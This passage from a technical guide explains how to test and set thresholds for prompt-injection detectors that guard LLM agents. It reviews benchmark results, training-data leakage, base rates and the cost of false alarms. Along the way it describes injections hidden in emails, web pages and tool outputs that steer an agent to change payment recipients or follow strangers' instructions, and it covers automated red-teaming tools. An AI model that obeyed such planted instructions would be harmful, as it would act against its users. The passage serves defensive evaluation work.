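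*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) learns the baseline from earlier runs by recording the order of the tool calls and the source of each argument. A classifier uses this record to allow a new action, block it or mark it as unclear. An unclear action goes through if its sensitive values are already known and come from trusted sources. Otherwise, an intent judge decides. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, this system blocked 94.3% of the injections that would have succeeded and allowed about 95% of harmless runs.

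The system stops one harmless run in 20, which is still a lot for an agent people use all day. It also asks the agent to report where its arguments came from, even though an injection may already have compromised the agent. The researchers acknowledge that these reports aren't fully trustworthy. ROPE avoids this problem by labelling text outside the agent.

A baseline needs to include the content of the tool calls. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on complete agent sessions. Detectors given only tool names and simple measures such as response length had an AUC of about 0.64. Adding the content of arguments and responses raised it above 0.89, and the best method reached 0.975. An attacker can change the recipient of an email without changing the sequence of tools, which helps explain the gap.

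Zavrak also found that detectors can memorise tasks. When the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the detector that didn't use content scored 0.898 instead of 0.640. Even the better results may partly reflect differences between models, because the harmless sessions came from eight models while all the attacks targeted one. The detector works only after a session has ended, so it can help an investigation but can't block a call.

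Anomaly detectors often raise false alarms because an agent's normal behavior varies. The same request may lead to different steps on different days, and Priya's agent may open 20 emails most weeks but 200 at the end of the quarter. Agents also malfunction without being attacked. *TrajAD* (2026), which describes a detector for agent failures, lists invented parameters, endless loops and redundant steps among the common anomalies. An alert for any of these may help the developer but would waste a security analyst's time. Zavrak cites an earlier attack detector that flagged 66.7% of harmless activity.

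Harmless software can also look exactly like an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unauthorised agents on company computers, compares an agent with an ordinary program that runs the same script and makes the same pattern of connections, but to a different remote service. A rule based on behaviour alone flags both or neither, so the detector also needs to check which service the program contacts. For the same reason, an alert about Priya's agent should include the request the agent was working on and who made it.

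Security teams can't simply reuse baselines built for employees. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They warn that a coding agent running many processes at once will look abnormal to older tools. They advise teams to collect at least 30 days of data before tuning their rules, starting with the riskiest agents. Those agents keep working during that month, so the team needs a control that doesn't depend on the baseline. The specialists recommend refusing every tool call that a policy doesn't explicitly permit. Priya's agent, for example, could be allowed to read invoices and draft replies from the first day but need her approval before sending anything to a new address.

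## Testing a detector before relying on it

A company choosing a detector for Priya's agent will find published scores for most candidates. Those scores come from other people's text, and a detector that does well on one collection can fail badly on another. The company therefore needs its own test before it lets a detector block anything:

1. Collect harmless items from the system itself, meaning the emails, tool outputs and user messages that the detector will score.
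2. Collect attacks of the kinds the company expects, and plant them where an outsider could really put them.
3. Divide both collections in two, keeping all the items from one task on the same side, and use one part to set the threshold.
4. Run the detector on the other part with that threshold, and report the TPR at a low FPR, such as 1% or 0.1%.
5. Count the tasks that false alarms would have stopped, as well as the items flagged.

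### Recording harmless and hostile tool outputs

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives a simple way to carry out the first two steps. Liu, who had no part in DataSentinel or PIGuard, used two benchmarks that list the correct tool calls for every task. Running those calls with no language model and no attack produces tool outputs that must be harmless. This yielded 339 outputs from 97 tasks in AgentDojo and 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline.

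A company could measure false alarms by replaying tasks its staff have already finished, using a copy of the system to avoid repeating payments. Unlike the benchmarks, a real mailbox may already contain attacks, so someone has to read the flagged items before counting them as false alarms.

Ordinary documents are a poor substitute for these records because they can make a detector's false alarm rate look much too low. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of the web pages in Liu's study and 1.2% of the business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

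To get hostile outputs, Liu planted attack text in the data and replayed the same calls. An output counted as injected if it differed from the clean run's output. Liu had first searched each output for the exact attack text, but AgentDojo rearranges line breaks when it formats its records. The search therefore missed every output that carried one common attack and labelled them all harmless, so a detector that flagged them correctly would have appeared to raise false alarms. Comparing the two runs also exposes the fault Shaw found, in which most of a benchmark's attack texts never reached the agent, since identical outputs mean the attack didn't arrive.

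For Priya's agent, the places to plant attacks include email bodies, attached invoices, calendar invitations and any supplier details that suppliers fill in themselves.

### Measuring at a low false-positive rate

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors need a very low false positive rate (FPR) because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. They tested Meta's first Prompt Guard on about 24,000 items from a benchmark built from public datasets. At the default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless items. Raising the threshold until the FPR was about 1% cut the share of attacks caught to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% at the same FPR on its own data.

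They also compared existing detectors with ones they trained themselves. The table shows why AUC is a poor basis for choosing between them.

| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught at 1% FPR | Attacks caught at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.874 | 13% | 9% |
| PIGuard (then called InjecGuard) | 0.765 | 20% | 7% |
| PromptShield on DeBERTa, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43% | 31% |
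| PromptShield on FLAN-T5, 223 million | 0.971 | 71% | 35% |
| PromptShield on FLAN-T5, 751 million | 0.985 | 56% | 41% |
| PromptShield on Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.998 | 95% | 65% |

A team should test a detector at the false positive rate it intends to run, because AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. Prompt Guard 1 has a much higher AUC than PIGuard, but it catches fewer attacks at a 1% false positive rate and more at 0.1%. The ranking of the two FLAN-T5 models also reverses.

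The 95% for the largest model may not carry over to other systems, because many of its training and test attacks follow the same four templates. Jacob and colleagues did vary the wording and source texts they put into those templates.

The threshold also needs to be set on data separate from the test items. Jacob and colleagues set each detector's threshold on the same items they used to test the detector, and later wrote that they should have used separate validation data. A threshold set this way fits the test items unusually well, so the false positive rate on new traffic will probably be different.

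In another experiment, they set thresholds on requests from applications, then measured the FPR on harmless chatbot conversations. A threshold that gave a 1% FPR on application requests gave 1.6% on conversations. For a version trained without conversations, a threshold set for 0.05% gave 0.32%, more than six times the target. Priya's company should therefore set separate thresholds for user messages and tool outputs, or at least check the FPR on each.

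Akinrele and Gowda, at the University of Nottingham, compared detectors and found that the best one changed with the test conditions, even after they averaged the results over three ways of dividing the data. They also warn that a detector can rank attacks above harmless prompts on average and still miss many attacks at a strict threshold.

### Fifteen detectors on the same tool outputs

Liu ran fifteen detectors and two model judges on three sets of data:

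- The AgentDojo set has 432 outputs with planted attacks and 585 harmless ones.
- The τ-bench set has 584 outputs with planted attacks, plus the 1,533 harmless ones. Liu took the attacks from InjecAgent, another public collection, and put them in product names, which a marketplace seller could write.
- The BIPIA set has 2,435 attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions, and 1,200 harmless texts.

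The table shows how many harmless outputs seven of the detectors flag at their default thresholds, and how many attacks they catch at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | AgentDojo: harmless outputs flagged | AgentDojo: attacks caught | τ-bench: harmless outputs flagged | τ-bench: attacks caught | BIPIA: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
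| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 46.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 4.4% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught 73% of the AgentDojo attacks but flagged 20% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Raising the threshold enough to fix the false alarms removed almost all the detections. One harmless output contained only a notice that a password had been updated, and PIGuard gave it the maximum score of 1.00.

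JasperLS, a detector from 2023, had the highest false-positive rates, flagging 78.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 93.1% of τ-bench's. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless outputs on either benchmark.

Liu measured how well one benchmark predicts another with Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of detectors and checks whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead:

correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

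A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. For attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), the correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, meaning they ranked only about half of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 detectors in the same order. The correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.28, or agreement on roughly 64% of pairs. With so few detectors, the 0.28 correlation is compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

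False alarms were more predictable. Their correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, which means that about five in six pairs of detectors ranked in the same order on both. A detector that often flags one system's harmless records is therefore likely to flag another's. A team can use a public FPR on tool outputs to shorten its list of candidates, but it can't safely use a public detection rate in the same way.

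The two judges were the general-purpose models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each received the user's request and one tool output, and judged whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught 55% to 57% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 54% to 78% of those on τ-bench. Llama's training data ends six months before AgentDojo was released, so Llama can't have memorised the benchmark. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, which have about 308 million parameters each, did better on both benchmarks.

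Liu also counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its harmless outputs. By that measure, PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks, and ProtectAI v2 69.1%. A detector that flags more outputs doesn't always block more tasks, because its false alarms may be concentrated in a few of them. Prompt Guard 1 flagged more of AgentDojo's harmless outputs than PIGuard (31.9% compared with 29.5%) but would have blocked fewer tasks (53.6%).

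### What the detectors had already seen

Data leakage occurs when test material, or something very close to it, is also in the training data. Liu could check only two of the fifteen detectors for it, because too little had been published about the others.

PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which are complete emails, tables and coding answers, some with attacks in them. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found that PIGuard's data includes 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half, none from the test half, and 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. The 95.1% in the table is PIGuard's score on the test half alone. Including the training half would raise it only to 97.9%, so PIGuard hadn't simply memorised the attacks. But both halves come from the same source and BIPIA places them in the same kinds of text, so the score shows how PIGuard does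 on familiar material.

PIGuard had also been trained on 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, it caught 52.1% of outputs carrying an attack it had been trained on and 55.8% of those carrying one it hadn't, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

Liu searched the five Horizon-Labs training sources that contain attacks on agents and found no attack from any of the three benchmarks. The training data did include attacks planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs similar in form to those it was trained on.

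That explains the results for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs well, but not every result in the table. Sheltron's training included agent inputs, according to its published description, yet it caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks. Prompt Guard 2's description mentions no such training, yet it did reasonably well on both agent benchmarks. The wording of the attacks probably matters too. AgentDojo's attacks are explicit orders to the model, which is the kind Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect. That would also explain why Jia and colleagues, who counted any diverting instruction as an attack, found that Prompt Guard 2 missed at least 70%.

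Liu's searches found only exact copies, so the actual overlap may be larger. A buyer can ask the seller which public datasets it used to train the detector, then leave those out of the test. Attacks the buyer writes itself are even less likely to be in the training data, provided it doesn't send them to the seller before the test.

### How the format changes the result

Structured tool outputs have a field name, such as "recipient", before each value. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% at the default threshold and left its detection rate almost unchanged. Similarly, PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the description files that accompany software projects, but only 5.6% after Liu removed the code for tables, badges and links.

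Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source. Labelling τ-bench's harmless records as tool results rather than "other" reduced Sheltron's false positive rate (FPR) from 85.6% to 4.4%. Sheltron can also take the user's request in a separate field, though its documentation doesn't describe that use. When Liu tried it, the FPR on the same records rose to 69.7%.

A developer who leaves out one label could get a far higher false alarm rate than the published one. The test should therefore use the same code that will send text to the detector in production, with the same labels, field names and method of splitting long documents.

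Better formatting won't make an unsuitable detector effective. With the field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%.

### Attacks that most detectors missed

BIPIA groups its attacks by aim, and an overall detection rate can hide large differences between the groups. Task-irrelevant injections are instructions to do something harmless that has nothing to do with the user's task. For example, one of Priya's emails might contain an instruction to add a cake recipe to the assistant's summary. PIGuard caught 93% of these injections, but its training had included BIPIA's material. Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and none of the other detectors or judges that Liu compared caught more than 20%.

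A company might accept these misses because a recipe in a summary does little damage. But the agent has still followed a stranger's instructions, and a detector that misses them may be relying on alarming words or dangerous actions rather than on whether the text diverts the agent from its task.

The other gaps were harder to predict. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that changed how the model answered the user's own question, but only 16% of those that tried to make it write actively harmful code. The Qwen judge caught 1% of the first group and 61% of the second. Liu used only one version of the question put to the judges, which asked about unrequested actions and tasks, so the judges might have caught more with a different question.

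Both agent benchmarks are simulations, and real web pages and business records are messier than theirs. Liu chose where to plant the τ-bench attacks, and planting them in product reviews might have favoured other detectors. Liu also tested no commercial service, set each 1% threshold on the same harmless items used for testing, and used only fixed attacks from public collections. Liu worked alone and used Anthropic's Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, but the code is public, so others can repeat the measurements. The large reversals between benchmarks matter more than the exact percentages, and a company should expect such reversals in its own comparisons.

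### Two very different figures for Prompt Guard 2

*Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, July 2026) reported that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 96% of one set of harmless requests and 98% of another. Liu reported false positive rates for the same detector of 0.6% or less on tool outputs and 0.1% on ordinary text. Addagada developed Semalith, a competing classifier, but that alone can't explain a gap this large.

The two studies used different kinds of harmless text. Addagada's first set has 208 requests that a user might type to an agent, taken from the AgentHarm benchmark, and the second comes from chatbot conversations. Liu's tool outputs are records and confirmations, which contain far fewer commands. But Prompt Guard 2 looks only for explicit overrides, so this difference should matter little. *SelfGrader* (2026) tested a detector listed only as "Prompt Guard" on harmless user prompts, and its FPR averaged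 just under 1%, with a maximum of 2.5% on one set. If that detector was version 2, the kind of text accounts for only a small part of the gap.

The way each study ran the detector is a more likely cause. Liu names the exact model, used a threshold of 0.5, and split long texts into 512-token segments, as Meta recommends. Addagada gives no threshold for Prompt Guard 2 and doesn't explain how it converted the model's output into a verdict. Addagada also cites a different web address for the model from the one Liu used.

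Detector versions are easy to confuse. The first Prompt Guard had separate "injection" and "jailbreak" labels, and Meta intended the injection label for filtering third-party content, not users' own messages. Jacob and colleagues found that it applied the injection label even to "hello!" and, after consulting Meta's developers, counted only the jailbreak label. Counting both labels on user messages would probably give an FPR close to 100%. Li and Liu's result for the first version on NotInject is consistent with this.

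Version 2 has only two labels, but according to Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard 2* documentation, Meta's files call them LABEL_0 and LABEL_1, so a programmer could also swap them by mistake. That seems less likely here, because a swapped detector would miss obvious attacks, and Addagada writes that Prompt Guard 2 "flags everything and catches everything". It even scored almost perfectly on AdvBench, a list of plainly harmful requests that mostly contain no override. This looks much more like the first version with both labels counted. Addagada's paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this, but a team could settle the question for its own use by running the model on 50 ordinary messages.

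The same paper contains an example of leakage. Semalith flagged none of the 208 harmless requests, a result highlighted in the paper's title. But an audit near the end of the paper found 169 matches between Semalith's training data and that set, so Semalith may have learned many of the test items as harmless.

### How many harmless items a test needs

A test with no false alarms doesn't prove that the FPR is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent harmless items produce no false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

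(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, so its false-positive rate on such outputs is probably below 0.9%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm.

The 3 rises to about 4.7 if the detector raises one false alarm, 6.3 if it raises two and 7.8 if it raises three. Prompt Guard 2 flagged two of the 339 outputs, so its upper bound is 6.3 / 339, or 1.9%. Wolf Defender flagged three, so its upper bound is 2.3%. Zero, two and three false alarms are too close together to rank these detectors.

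The formula assumes that the items are independent, and tool outputs often aren't. The 339 outputs came from 97 tasks, and several outputs from one task may concern the same calendar or bank account. If we count tasks instead, zero blocked out of 97 gives an upper bound of about 3.1%. Thousands of copies of "Password updated" would add almost nothing to a test, so a team should remove near-duplicates before counting its items. It can record how often each one occurs and use those counts later to estimate the number of alarms.

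Leakage also reduces the useful sample. If each of the 169 matches in Semalith's training data was with a different request, only 39 of the 208 requests were new to it. No false alarms in 39 requests gives an upper bound of nearly 8% on the false alarm rate.

Setting a threshold takes even more data than checking one. An FPR of 1% on the 585 harmless outputs in Liu's AgentDojo set allows about six false alarms, so a handful of unusual outputs determines the threshold. The Llama judge caught 55% of attacks at that threshold, but the 95% interval ran from 27% to 75% because a few harmless outputs had very high scores. At an FPR of 0.1%, the same set would allow less than one false alarm. To have ten harmless items above the threshold at that rate, a team needs about 10,000 harmless items.

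The number of attacks in a test limits how precisely the test can measure the TPR. If a detector catches 80 of 100 independent attacks, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. If it catches 320 of 400, the margin is about 4 points.

### Thousands of attacks may be one attack

Attacks are even less likely than harmless records to be independent, because companies often collect attacks with automated red-teaming tools, which generate them against a company's own system and keep the ones that work. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such tools by running both against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

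The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attack methods. The most successful method worked on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the copy trained on the smaller one.

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons. But in three of the four, including the one that favoured the larger collection, the gap was only one or two tasks out of 40. The researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates don't describe typical tasks (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*).

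A second experiment gives better evidence of repetition. The researchers used a language model to describe each attack's strategy, then measured how well the strategies collected so far explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the second of nine rounds. Both tools kept adding attacks, but mostly reworded old ones. The researchers also trained a new tool, rewarding it for finding unfamiliar strategies. It reached about 0.60, though its training had used the same kind of score.

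He et al. studied the training of agents, but repetition would also distort a detector's test results. Suppose a company has 1,000 attacks that use ten strategies, and 900 of them use the same one. A detector that recognises only that strategy would catch 90% of the attacks but none that use the other nine. The company should sort its attacks by strategy and aim, report a detection rate for each group, and keep all rewordings of an attack in the same set when it splits the data.

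Attackers who adapt to a defence do far better than fixed test sets suggest, even when those sets are varied. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *PIArena* that many defences first reported as effective later proved to have limited robustness. A company can get a more realistic estimate by giving authorised testers a copy of its system and a fixed number of hours, then recording how long they take to get an attack past the detector and whether the agent acts on it. It should repeat this exercise and the test on harmless traffic whenever it changes the detector, the agent's model or the format of a tool's output.

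## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of false alarms

Testing a detector on a company's own data gives its TPR and FPR at each threshold. To choose a threshold, the company also needs to know how common attacks are in its traffic and how much harm each missed attack or false alarm causes.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1%. The detector flags 70 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so its precision is 70 / 1,069, or 6.5%. With an FPR of 0.05% and the same TPR, it would flag only about 50 harmless requests, and its precision would be about 58%.

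For a base rate b, the general formula is

precision = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

The table applies it to a detector with a TPR of 70%.

| Base rate | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 89% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 41% | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 12% |

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge results like these, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that detects network intrusions. His hypothetical network produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. With a TPR of 70%, the software needed an FPR of 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 58%. The first example gave the same precision because its FPR was also half the base rate. Catching every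 intrusion at the same FPR would have raised precision only to about two-thirds. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed attacks do.

Injection detectors that do very well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained an encoder that achieved an F1 score of 0.988 on held-out data. From its error rates, they calculated that its precision would be 89% if one request in ten were an attack, 43% if one in 100 were, and 7% if one in 1,000 were.

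A low base rate also makes the unflagged traffic look reassuring. In the first example, 99.97% of the requests that the detector lets through are harmless, but 99.9% would be harmless without any detector.

### How common attacks are

The base rate is usually the least certain number in the calculation. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Pattern matching mostly found harmless text, such as security articles that quote attacks, so Google had its Gemini model classify the matches, and people reviewed the results. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions telling AI agents to stay away. The malicious category, which included attempts to steal data or delete files, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February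 2026, but Google found only a few attempts at data theft, all unsophisticated.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and got 27,860 matches. Only 12,075 (43%) were real injections, and these appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. Only 13 of these were meant to extract data, while about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems.

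At that rate, an agent that opened 20 random pages a day would encounter an injection about once every 17 years. Agents don't choose pages at random, though, and all the Common Crawl injections came from 285 hosts, so how often an agent encounters one depends heavily on whether it visits those hosts. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so an agent that receives only the visible text would never read them. The keyword search will have missed injections with unfamiliar wording.

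More importantly, the archive contains no private email or sites that require a login. Someone who wants the bank statements in Priya's mailbox can email her directly instead of waiting for her agent to find a web page.

Figures from live traffic also have limits. Anthropic reported that its CBRN system flagged 0.05% of traffic, but the base rate of attacks could be higher or lower, and the figure covers only one kind of jailbreak and no prompt injection.

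A team can estimate its own base rate by reading a random sample of flags. If 13 out of 200 are attacks, then about 70 of the 1,069 flags in the first example are real. With a TPR of 70%, this implies about 100 attacks a day. The estimate depends on the TPR, which comes from test attacks that may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

Subtracting the expected false alarms from the total number of flags is much less reliable. If the true false positive rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the team would get 100 extra false alarms, count them as attacks, and more than double its estimate of the base rate.

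*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision for a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, which can raise the base rate and therefore the precision. For Priya's agent, this could mean checking emails that lead to a payment more strictly than those that only go into a summary.

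### How errors add up over a task

One false alarm can stop a harmless task, so the formula for the windows of a long document also applies to an agent's tool outputs. If a detector has an FPR of f on each of k outputs, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless tasks it stops is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a task requires an agent to read 20 benign emails and any flagged email stops the task, a detector with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% per email will stop about 18% of such tasks, assuming its errors are independent. To stop only 1% of them, the detector would need an FPR of about 0.05% per email.

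False alarms often cluster because outputs from the same task resemble one another. If an agent reads 20 emails from one supplier, all with the same footer, the detector may flag all of them or none. For a given false alarm rate, clustering reduces the number of tasks that fail, but the same people may be affected every time. A 1% task failure rate could mean that one employee in 100 has an agent that never works, so a team should also count how many users are affected.

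Liu's replay of harmless AgentDojo tasks shows how much the clustering of false alarms can matter. The tasks averaged 3.5 tool outputs each. If errors were independent and all tasks were the same length, Prompt Guard 1 would have stopped 74% of them, but the replay put the figure at 54%. For ProtectAI's first detector, the same calculation was almost exact, at 12%, because each of its 12 false alarms fell in a different task.

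Uneven task lengths also change the result. Suppose half of an agent's tasks involve one output and half involve 39, so the average is still 20. At a 1% FPR with independent errors, the detector stops 1% of the short tasks and 32% of the long ones, or about 17% overall. This is slightly lower than the 18% for equal lengths, but the failures are concentrated in the long tasks, which would take a person the most time to do by hand.

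### What a false alarm costs

The most immediate harm from a false alarm is a failed task. At their default thresholds, the 15 detectors Liu tested would have stopped between 0% and 98% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a model's mistaken refusal by rephrasing the request, whereas a detector placed in front of the model blocks the request before the model receives it.

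Some false alarms cause only extra checks. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a full set of defences unnecessarily examined or filtered 5.7% of harmless documents. If the errors were independent, 69% of tasks with 20 documents would include at least one false alarm. The defended system kept 94.3% of its performance on standard tests, and the paper attributes most of the loss to longer inputs and rearranged prompts rather than false alarms.

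A blocked customer may also contact support or leave. Companies can look for these effects in their own records, for example by comparing support requests and abandoned sessions after a block with those after an ordinary answer. Some customers will leave without complaining, so counting only complaints underestimates the harm.

Analysts' time is easier to estimate. At five minutes each, the 1,069 daily flags in the first example would take 89 hours to review.

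If most alarms are false, people may ignore them or turn the detector off. Axelsson drew on research into the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, because no one had run similar experiments in computer security. He judged that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms were false. A company should therefore record who disables a detector or adds exceptions to it, and why.

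### When blocking is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that a request is an attack, C_false the cost of blocking a harmless request, and C_miss the cost of letting an attack through. If correct decisions cost nothing, blocking costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and allowing the request costs p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

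Suppose a shop has a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. If the chatbot blocks a customer's question, the customer phones the shop, which costs $3 in staff time. A successful jailbreak produces a silly poem and costs the shop $1. The shop should block a request only if the probability of an attack is above 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%.

Suppose an agent pays suppliers. Blocking a genuine payment costs $10 because a clerk has to check it, while a fraudulent payment costs $5,000. The company should block a payment if the probability of an attack is above 10 / 5,010, or about 0.2%.

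If the payment agent and the chatbot both used the detector from the first example, a flagged input would have a 6.5% chance of being an attack. That is high enough for the payment agent to block it, but not for the chatbot. Even with an FPR of 0.05%, the chance would be only 58%, so the chatbot should still answer.

Some actions are too risky to allow even when the detector doesn't flag them. If 1% of payment requests were attacks, about 0.3% of the unflagged ones would still be attacks. This is above the 0.2% limit, so the rule would block every payment, flagged or not. The company would need a better detector or a separate safeguard for payments.

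The choice of threshold depends on costs that are hard to estimate. Large losses are rare, so a company may have no examples of its own. Some of the harm may fall on customers or suppliers, and an attacker who succeeds once may repeat the attack.

Not every missed attack succeeds. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on injections found on the web, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed up to 8% of the injections when they received a page as plain text, but models followed only 0.2% to 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. If 1% of missed attacks on the payment agent succeeded, the average cost of a miss would fall from $5,000 to $50. The limit for blocking would then rise from 0.2% to 17%, so the agent should allow a payment that has a 6.5% chance of being fraudulent. Relying on the 1% figure would be risky, because most of the web injections were crude and an attacker who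 targeted the company would probably do better.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a missed attack to the cost of a false alarm, so a team that can't estimate either cost in dollars can ask how many harmless requests it would block to stop one attack. If the answer is 20, it should block a request when the probability of an attack is above 1/21, or about 5%. The team can also set a separate threshold for each action. If wrongly blocking a payment costs $10 and a missed attack loses the full payment, the threshold would be 20% for a $40 payment and 0.025% for a $40,000 one.

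### Turning scores into probabilities

The blocking rule needs a probability, but a detector's score usually isn't one. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of items with that score that are attacks. For example, 80% of the items scoring 0.8 should be attacks. A team can check this by grouping live items by score, reading a sample from each group and counting the attacks.

Scores calibrated on a test set overstate the chance of an attack if attacks are rarer in live traffic. Suppose half the items in a test set are attacks, and a score of 0.9 correctly means a 90% chance of an attack, or odds of 9 to 1. If live traffic has 999 harmless requests for every attack, and both kinds resemble those in the test set, the odds at that score fall to 9 to 999, a probability of only 0.9%. Under these conditions, the payment agent should block at a score of about 0.67, and the chatbot should block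 only at 0.9997 or higher.

Recalibration can't remove false alarms that have very high scores. Shire and Kim gave their encoder 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and 32% of them scored 0.9 or higher. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in other safety classifiers on NotInject. Their average confidence in false positives ranged from about 65% to 99%, although some averages cover only one prompt.

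A common way to recalibrate a detector is temperature scaling, which divides its raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. With a constant of 2, a raw score of 4 gives a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.98. Prompts keep the same ranking, so this separates attacks from harmless prompts no better than moving the threshold does. Shire and Kim found no threshold that gave their encoder both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. The lowest false positive rate it could reach while meeting the F1 requirement was 23%.

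Hard negatives helped only with prompts like those in the training data. After the researchers added 419 examples to the training set, the FPR on similar prompts written for the benchmark fell from 48% to 0.1%. On the prompts from public collections, it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. This adds to the doubt that the gains Hashmi and colleagues measured on NotInject would carry over to real mail.

Developers also need to set the threshold again whenever the detector changes. Shire and Kim trained the same encoder five times from different random starting points, and its best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although its F1 score hardly changed. Rewording a judge's prompt can change its behavior just as much. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four versions of a judge's prompt. One caught 11% of indirect injections with an FPR of 1.4%, while another caught 93% with an FPR of 18.9%. That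 version also flagged 91% of the harmless emails from BIPIA.

### Using two thresholds

With a single blocking threshold, the system treats a somewhat suspicious request like either a harmless one or an obvious attack. A second, lower threshold lets the system allow such a request but alert a reviewer.

Suppose a review costs a and prevents a share r of the harm from an attack. The average costs of the three responses are:

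- Allow: p × C_miss
- Alert: a + p × (1 − r) × C_miss
- Block: (1 − p) × C_false

For example, suppose a wrongly blocked request costs $50, a missed attack costs $1,000, and a review costs $5 and prevents 80% of the harm on average. Alerting is the cheapest response when the probability of an attack is between 0.6% and 18%, and blocking is cheapest above that. A system that could only allow or block requests would start blocking at 4.8%. At that probability, blocking and allowing each cost about $48 on average, while alerting costs about $15.

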